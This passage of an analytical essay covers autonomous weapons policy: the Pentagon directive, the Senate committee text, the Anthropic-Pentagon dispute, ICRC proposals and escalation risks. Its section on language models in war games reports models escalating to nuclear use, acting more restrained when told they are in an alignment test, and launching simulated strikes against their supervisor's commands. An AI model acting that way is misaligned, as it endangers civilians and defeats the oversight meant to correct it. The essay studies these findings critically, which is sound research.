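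When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirements of the senior review, except for the legal review. The 2026 defence act requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*). The notice must be unclassified, but the department may add a classified annex. Congress therefore learns of a waiver after the decision and possibly after the first attacks. The notice is still useful because a department that has to explain each waiver is less likely to make waivers routine.

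The Directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires a weapon to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, and the three officials decide what is robust enough. They are senior to the people developing the weapon, but they work for the department that wants it.

### Whether officials follow the Pentagon's rules

A principle can fail because people ignore it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published some evidence on how often this happens, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO asked ten officials, who worked on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, how far their teams followed six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The projects included tools that automatically identify targets.

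Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, as the tenets encourage. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. That figure is harder to interpret, because more careful teams find more risks.

Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. The Directive is binding, so officials may follow it more closely.

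The staffing figures are more worrying, because an army can hardly offer its institutions as a safeguard against an unreliable machine if it doesn't staff them. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten positions for the division that teaches its staff about responsible AI. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the GAO found it was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told the GAO that they could follow the guidelines better if they had more access to people who understood them.

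### The revision of the Directive

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which requires AI to be reliable and controllable, also orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. It gives little detail about what should change. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

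The deadline for the revision was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it. The Pentagon may have done so without announcing it, as it had with other rule changes that year. If it has not replaced the 2023 version, that version still applies.

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions (Gallego, 2026). He feared that a hurried revision would shorten testing or weaken human judgment. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the country would withdraw American basing or overflight rights.

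Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to put reliability first in its weapons. Armies have a strong interest in weapons that work, but they have a stronger interest in protecting their own troops than in protecting foreign civilians. Horowitz still thought Congress should pass a law that puts humans at the centre of decisions to use force.

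Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, warned that any policy may be out of date six months after the government adopts it. A yearly review partly deals with this by letting officials update the rules for new technology, but they could also use it to rewrite the rules to suit a weapon they already want.

### A doctrine that anticipates full autonomy

In April 2026, in one of its unannounced changes, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint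 force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This forecast of what the armed forces may need does not authorise any weapon. The same document acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to address them but does not provide any. The new version also gives more attention to reducing civilian harm, and a Joint Staff spokesperson called both changes significant.

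When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply describes current practice, so it can be true even if the doctrine's forecast later comes true. It is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the official did not define a critical operational decision. Nobody approves the shot when a Phalanx gun fires at a missile, so either the official does not count that shot as a critical decision or a human is not always in the loop.

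A department official gave NOTUS a similar assurance, citing Directive 3000.09. But the Directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment, which can come long before the attack, and it includes a procedure for approving weapons that operate with nobody in the loop. A minister or voter who relied on that assurance would think the rule was much stricter than it is. In November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, used wording closer to the Directive's when he said there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

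### What the Senate committee proposed

The Pentagon can change a directive or a doctrine by itself, but it can't change a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence act for 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, which accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also turn the Directive's review process into law and require that a weapon

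- allow human operators to supervise it,
- include ways to intervene or end its operation,
- have a fail-safe mechanism that enables manual control,
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

These requirements partly specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, a phrase the text keeps but, as NOTUS noted, does not define. Their effect would depend on how the Pentagon interprets them. For example, if it took them to require manual control throughout the flight, they would forbid autonomy whenever the enemy jams the radio link. If it took them to require only that the drone have a manual control mechanism at takeoff, a jammed drone would be legal even though nobody could use the mechanism.

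The rule on records has a similar difficulty, because a trained model can log the camera footage and its own confidence score, but not how it reached its choice in a form that an investigator could check.

The committee also wanted a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be the most valuable part. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they reveal faults sooner, and if one unit discovered an error, the army could ground the same model everywhere. To calculate a failure rate, however, analysts would also need to know how many attacks went as intended.

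The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In the same year, the Pentagon asked to cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can ignore the request, but the office can't meet a legal duty to test thoroughly without enough testers.

The text would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is the only absolute ban on delegating a decision in the committee's framework, and it applies to a decision that nobody could test a machine on. The text would still allow AI to help choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

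In early December, it was still uncertain whether any of this would become law. The House and Senate were negotiating a final act in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and no public report showed whether the provisions on autonomy were still in it. If the final act omits them, Congress may consider them again. The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains. A Republican majority had already accepted the text in committee, so its support is not limited to Democrats.

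### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress was still deciding on its rules, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, had already tried to enforce two of its own. The Pentagon began using the company's Claude model in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. According to a company court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted that September on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

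The Pentagon did not accept the exceptions. On 27 February 2026, the day after Amodei published his refusal, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that the company had held a $200 million contract and been the first to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks.

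OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but may not use them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require human control over each attack, so this restriction may rule out very little. OpenAI also said that the agreement holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed. If so, later weakening the Directive would not loosen the terms.

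Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an *adversary* will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that law, because a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract does not fit the definition. According to The Vanguard USA, the judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

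The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, two to one. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. Anthropic objects that this reading turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The objection is reasonable, since nearly every AI supplier trains its models to refuse something.

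On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by then. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The two courts that have ruled so far decided what two procurement laws allow the Pentagon to do to a supplier that sets such conditions. They did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether a supplier *ought* to set those conditions.

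Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment, this is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic case.

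### Should a supplier be able to set conditions?

The best case for letting a supplier set limits starts with the fact that the developer has seen the model fail in ways the buyer has not. The developer may also be partly responsible if the model later kills the wrong people. People don't accuse a manufacturer of overriding builders when it rates a crane for five tons. People are also generally free to refuse to help make something they think is wrong, and a company that states its terms before the sale leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere. The Pentagon went elsewhere, and Hindustan Times reports that it still uses models from Google and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk's Grok. Finally, public rules may be too weak. If the Directive's key phrase has no definition and Congress has not acted, a supplier's refusal could be the only firm limit on how an army uses that model.

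The first argument for leaving the decision to elected government is that voters can remove a president or a senator but not the head of a company. Whether a country uses autonomous weapons could affect whether it wins a war, and an executive who can decide that by contract has a power nobody gave him. People who like Anthropic's two exceptions might object to those of another supplier, which might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally, or allow autonomous weapons but forbid the safeguards that slow them down. Suppliers also don't see secret intelligence about what an enemy is about to field. And soldiers need to know before a battle that their equipment will work as ordered throughout it.

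The comparison with the crane also has a weakness. A five-ton rating lets the buyer check whether a load is allowed, but Amodei's statement gives no error rate at which Claude would become reliable enough. The Pentagon therefore had no test it could pass, and Anthropic would still have decided whether its own condition was met. A supplier that set a limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000, and specified the trials needed to show it, would be acting much more like the crane manufacturer.

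These arguments conflict less if we distinguish refusing to supply a model from being able to switch it off later. The government's case is very strong against a company that could disable a system during a battle, and the memorandum is right to forbid that. The case is much weaker against a company that declines to sell its model for one purpose, because soldiers don't come to depend on a model they never received. A refusal that engineers train into the model falls in between. The company sets it before delivery, but soldiers encounter it during the mission, so they should at least know about it in advance.

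The argument for elected government clearly justifies declining to buy from a company, but barring every contractor from using its products in military work needs evidence that the products are dangerous when contractors use them. The parties disputed that danger in court. Others disagree about which position better serves national security. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited the company's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models.

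The democratic argument is most convincing when elected representatives have made the rule. But officials wrote the Directive, and the Pentagon approved its targeting doctrine without publishing it. These rules are still more accountable than a private contract, because voters can replace the government and Congress can overrule it. If Congress passed something like the Senate committee's text, suppliers would have much less reason to add conditions of their own.

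As long as another company will sell a similar model, a supplier's refusal may change which model an army uses, and perhaps how good that model is, but it will not stop the army from building the weapon. Only rules that bind every supplier and every army could prevent that.

### The Red Cross proposal and the talks in Geneva

The ICRC has proposed rules of that kind since 2021. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to apply force directly against human beings.

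For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends a combination of limits:

- on targets, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature,
- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates,
- on situations, for example by keeping the weapon away from places where there are civilians, and
- on supervision, so that a human can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

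Under these limits, the drone in the evacuated valley could probably operate, at least while its link worked, because a tracked artillery gun is military by nature. The limits would rule out the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature, civilians were present, and the drone had no antenna, so nobody could intervene. A Harpy would need a target profile that excluded civilian radars and a limit on how long it could search.

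The proposal is stricter than the Directive about both people and places, but it has gaps too. The ban on targeting people would not protect the crew of a targeted tank. The ICRC has also not supplied a number, or even a method, for deciding what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. Supporters of autonomy could object that the ban on targeting people would remain even if a machine made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. People who object in principle to machines choosing whom to kill want a ban that applies however accurate the machine is.

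The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026, two months after agreeing on how to characterise the weapons, the states instead gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. It could become a protocol that binds only the states that join it, or a non-binding declaration.

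The states have now agreed to produce something, which goes further than another mandate to talk. But they work by consensus, so a single government can weaken or block the text to keep its options open. Two years is also a long time given how quickly armies are adopting these weapons. Ukraine already uses Hornets in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants its new autonomous warfare command to reach its first operational stage by October 2027. States negotiating in 2028 may have to decide whether to give up weapons their armies already depend on.

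### Criteria without numbers

None of these rules states how often a weapon may be wrong. The acceptable rate depends on the weapon and on where the army uses it, which is a good reason not to write a single figure into a treaty or law. But a law could require officials to choose a figure for each weapon and each kind of place before testing begins. Otherwise, they can look at the results first and then decide that the weapon was reliable enough.

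The table compares written rules. It omits the Geneva instrument because states have not yet written it, and Anthropic's condition because it is a refusal rather than a standard that a weapon could meet.

| Criterion | Article 36 | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trump's June 2026 memorandum | Senate committee text | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated reliability | Only as far as legality depends on it | Yes, in realistic tests | Yes, by test methods still to come | Yes, in realistic tests | Effects must be predictable |
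| Bounded use | Lawyers may attach limits | Time and area | No | Through the review it would make law | Targets, time, area, scale and situation |
| Ability to stop | No | Yes, operators can deactivate functions | Yes, as "controllability" | Yes, with manual control | Yes |
| Records | No | Auditable technology, but no log of each attack | No | Target selection and incidents | No |
| Named responsibility | The state | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties | Commanders and operators | Leaves it to existing law |
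| Independent review | No, the state reviews itself | Senior officials in the same department | No | The Pentagon's own test office | No |
| Numerical threshold | None | None | None | None | None |

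## Effects on war beyond the single attack

The rules for autonomous weapons mostly concern how a weapon carries out a single attack. An army could follow them in every attack and still do more harm over a whole war than it would have with soldiers. Autonomy may change how often the army attacks, how readily its government goes to war, and whether anyone can refuse to take part.

### More attacks

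In the invented figures used earlier, unaided humans caused 40 wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks and the machine alone caused 20. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks a month with human crews, then switches to machines and makes 3,000, because machines are cheaper and need fewer people. Wrongful deaths rise from 40 a month to 60, because the number of attacks triples while deaths per attack only halve.

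If a machine halves the number of deaths per attack, an army that attacks twice as often causes as many deaths as before. If the machine cuts deaths per attack by 90%, the army causes as many deaths as before when it attacks ten times as often. The law does not prevent this increase in attacks, because proportionality compares the harm expected from each attack with the advantage of that attack. Every attack could pass that test even if total deaths rose.

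The number of attacks is likely to increase, since these weapons are partly meant to make cheap strikes possible in large numbers. When Pete Hegseth announced a new American command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he said the country needed "both quality and quantity", according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A commander who would never have risked a pilot to destroy one supply truck may well send a drone to do it. The extra attacks would therefore tend to hit less valuable targets, for which the law permits less civilian harm.

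The number of attacks would stay the same only if something other than cost and staff limited it. How often a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles depends on how many the enemy launches, and the crew gains nothing by shooting more often. An army might also already be attacking every lawful target it can find, though its drones may then find more. Otherwise somebody has to impose a limit, such as a monthly ceiling on attacks or on expected civilian deaths across the campaign. Commanders might treat the ceiling as an allowance to use up, but without one, no particular person is responsible for the total.

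More attacks can also save lives if they shorten the war. If the army in this example needs 18 months to win with human crews but only four with machines, wrongful deaths fall from 720 to 240. If the war with machines lasts more than a year, the machines cause more wrongful deaths than human crews would have. It is hard to predict which will happen, particularly when the enemy has machines too. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones in enormous numbers without bringing the war to a quick end.

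### Whether wars become easier to start

Strawser argued for using unmanned weapons because they keep soldiers alive. Some critics think this is also a danger, because governments hesitate to go to war partly for fear that their own soldiers will die and voters will blame them. If machines do most of the fighting, governments may start wars they would otherwise have avoided, and using machines does not protect the people who live where those wars are fought.

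There is reasonable evidence that casualties restrain governments. The political scientist John Mueller showed in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as American casualties mounted. Low risk to soldiers has also helped a government avoid one of the checks on war. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, President Obama's administration argued that it could continue past a legal limit of 60 days without Congress's approval, partly because the operation involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties.

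Neither case involved autonomous weapons, and crewed aircraft flew many of the missions over Libya. Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots safe. Autonomy would therefore add to the effect mainly by replacing people whom remote control can't replace, such as infantry in areas where radio signals are jammed, and by letting a few people run a large force. How much this would change decisions about war is a guess. Leaders also worry about money, retaliation and defeat, and they would still have those worries with a robot army.

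A lower threshold could also make some justified wars easier to start. Fear of casualties was one reason governments did not send troops to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. But machines would make unjust wars easier to start too, and governments that start them usually claim they are justified.

Another reply is that cheap weapons help the defender. Ukraine had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia and turned to inexpensive drones, which cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate reported by The Korea Times. A government that expects such losses may decide not to invade. Ukraine's experience shows that a weaker country can inflict heavy losses on an invader, but it does not show that the prospect of such losses deters invasion. Russia invaded before Ukraine had drones in such numbers, and it has kept fighting despite the losses.

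The reply also depends on the attacker sending people. If the invading force is mostly machines, the defender's drones destroy equipment, and the invader loses money instead of soldiers. Cheap autonomous weapons should therefore deter best when only the defender has them, and that is unlikely to last.

### Machines that react to each other

Two governments could also end up in a war that neither decided to start if their autonomous systems reacted to each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to set the price of a textbook about flies. One program kept its price just below the other seller's, while the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price of a copy to more than $23 million.

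Armed machines could do something similar. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with autonomous boats. One side's boats answer an attack with equal force, and the other's answer with 25% more, to discourage further attacks. Then a boat mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. After ten exchanges, the second side is using about nine times as much force as at the start. If people approved each response and every exchange took a day, the two governments would have ten days to talk to each other. At a minute per exchange, they would have only ten minutes, and they might need that time just to find out what happened.

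Each navy can test its own boats thoroughly, but not against the enemy's software, which is secret. Two systems that are reliable alone can therefore be dangerous together. Jamming may add to the risk of accidents. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* reports that a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member, by mistake in May 2026. Russian interference with an autonomous system is one possible explanation. People had time to work out that this was a mistake, but they might not have that time in the strait.

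Engineers could make the boats stop firing after a set number of shots until a human approves more. Stock exchanges have similar automatic trading halts. But an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, whereas a navy can stop only its own boats and may lose them if the enemy's keep firing.

### Language models in war games

Language models could affect escalation by advising leaders how to respond to an attack or by choosing the response themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented countries dealing with each other for 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight. The model chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even when the game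 began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long obsolete, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Newer models escalated much further in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides declared an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

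The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Only some scenarios had deadlines, however, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

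Payne's game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Human players who wanted to win might have escalated too.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got what looks like the opposite result. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, separate multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

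Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. In Payne's study, the two players made about 31 decisions per game between them. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, 47% of games would include nuclear use. The rules of the game probably explain much of the rest of the difference.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer each time for only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

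Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average over 6,400 answers was 20.7. Adding one sentence that described the question as a test of alignment with human values lowered the average to 7.3 and made all 20 models less willing. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, while civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it. A model that seems restrained in a safety test may therefore be less restrained when a military headquarters uses it.

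None of these studies shows how often a model would escalate a real war. The models responded to simplified written scenarios, and nobody had adapted them for military use. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so generals might be inconsistent too. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But there is good reason not to let them make smaller decisions about escalation either, because an army can't rely on a test result that may change with the wording of the question or the approach of a deadline.

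### Orders that people can refuse

A leader who wants to seize power or massacre civilians normally needs thousands of people to cooperate. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted a KGB unit called Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. With a mostly robotic force, such a leader might need only a few dozen operators and technicians, and could choose them for their loyalty.

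Suppose each person who receives an unlawful order has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. If 1,000 soldiers receive the order, somebody will almost certainly expose it, but with only 20 operators the chance is about 18%. Real soldiers tend to do what their comrades do, so their choices are not independent, and in many of history's massacres hardly anyone refused to take part. Refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but it can still work after courts and parliaments have failed.

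Legal and technical limits on command might replace soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Engineers could require several people to authorise an attack with separate digital keys, prevent armed drones from operating over the country's own cities, and send a copy of every order to an inspector outside the army. Such limits could be more dependable than a frightened conscript, but whoever controls the software can remove them. In a coup, that may be the person they are supposed to restrain.

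At least one key would therefore have to belong to someone the head of government can't dismiss, such as a judge, and the drones would have to stop working if anyone bypassed that key. This seems feasible at home, where an army should hardly ever need an armed drone, but it is much harder abroad, where an enemy could ground the whole fleet by attacking the judge's key.

A machine might also refuse unlawful orders itself. But the army would have to trust it to recognise unlawful orders, and it could disobey good orders too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands. Suppliers can't easily act as the check either, because Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable AI that soldiers depend on.

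### The argument from competition

Many officials think their country can't risk holding back, whatever the dangers. In Britain, this view has begun to change what ministers say. In 2023 the defence minister James Cartlidge told Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, according to News' *UK minister* (2023). In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence started reviewing its rules on autonomy, TecnoAndroid reports. The armed forces minister, Al Carns, later told a drone conference in Riga that humans should normally supervise military operations, but that Britain needs to be able to remove them in some circumstances. He added that its adversaries might not observe the same limits, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*. Other NATO countries are having similar debates, Semafor reports.

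Another British minister, Luke Pollard, was more reassuring. He told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that Britain would use autonomous weapons with "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Cartlidge had used the same phrase in 2023. British policy could change a great deal under that wording. It fits both Pollard's assurance and Carns's exception, since a government could decide that the appropriate involvement in a jammed area ends before take-off.

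The United States is reorganising its forces around drones and robots. Hegseth wants a four-star officer to lead the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which would speed up the adoption of these machines across the armed forces. He said that war was "changing faster than the process to support it" and that Ukraine had shown the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports.

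The National Law Review explains that the president could create the command under existing law, but that the Senate would have to confirm its commander and that its planned powers over budgets and purchasing may require legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to a November memo that Vincent obtained.

Despite its name, the command would also deal with weapons that are not fully autonomous, and creating it would not change the approval process in Directive 3000.09. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would give the command authority over operational testing, so the organisation that tests the drones would also be under pressure to field them quickly.

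The argument that armies need autonomous weapons to compete is strongest when lives are at stake as well as military advantage. Russia already uses drones that pick their own targets, and no treaty is likely to stop this soon. An army that insists on human approval may find that jamming makes its drones useless in the most important battles. If it loses those battles, its soldiers die and towns fall to an enemy that may do civilians far more harm than a faulty drone would. Waiting is dangerous too, because a country that hasn't developed and tested autonomous weapons in peacetime may have to improvise them during a war.

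Suppose autonomous drones could save a town but would wrongly kill 20 people, and 500 civilians would die if the town fell. A government that held the drones back because of the 20 would owe the families of the 500 a strong justification.

This is a good argument for research and testing, and sometimes for using the weapons. It is less convincing as a basis for general policy, because rivals can use it too. If two countries drop human approval to get ahead of each other, neither ends up ahead, and civilians on both sides face weapons used with less care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same pressure across AI development, where races encourage developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Both countries would gain from an agreement to keep human approval, but each would need to check that the other was complying, which is hard when a software update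 can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch is more hopeful. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, she argues that smaller states can create norms that major powers eventually follow, and cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

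### Whether necessity lowers the standard

Necessity can lower the reliability required of a system, because Simpson and Müller's tolerance level for errors depends partly on how valuable the system is. A drone that saves a town may reasonably have a higher error rate than one that saves some fuel.

Necessity does not lower the legal minimum. States wrote the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to bind armies fighting for survival, so a country can't set them aside because it is losing. Necessity is also not evidence that a weapon meets whatever standard applies. It only makes the consequences of insisting on the standard worse, and those consequences may be terrible.

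An army under pressure can accept weaker evidence that a weapon is reliable if it also restricts where the weapon is used. Suppose that one drone has completed 300 trials without a false alarm, which puts its false-alarm rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, and another has completed 3,000, which puts it below about 0.1%. Both detect nearly all combatants. If the army uses the first drone where combatants and civilians are equally numerous, and the second where there are ten civilians for every combatant, the upper limit for both is about one civilian flagged for every 100 combatants. An emergency at a front line that most civilians have fled might therefore justify using the less tested drone there, but not over a city.

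The necessity also has to be specific. The argument that adversaries won't wait applies equally to every weapon on every day, so it can't help a commander decide whether to launch this one. A more specific claim might be that guns in a certain valley are shelling a town tonight, the enemy is jamming every communications link, and no crewed aircraft can get there. Other people can check that claim, and it stops being a reason for autonomy when a link comes back.
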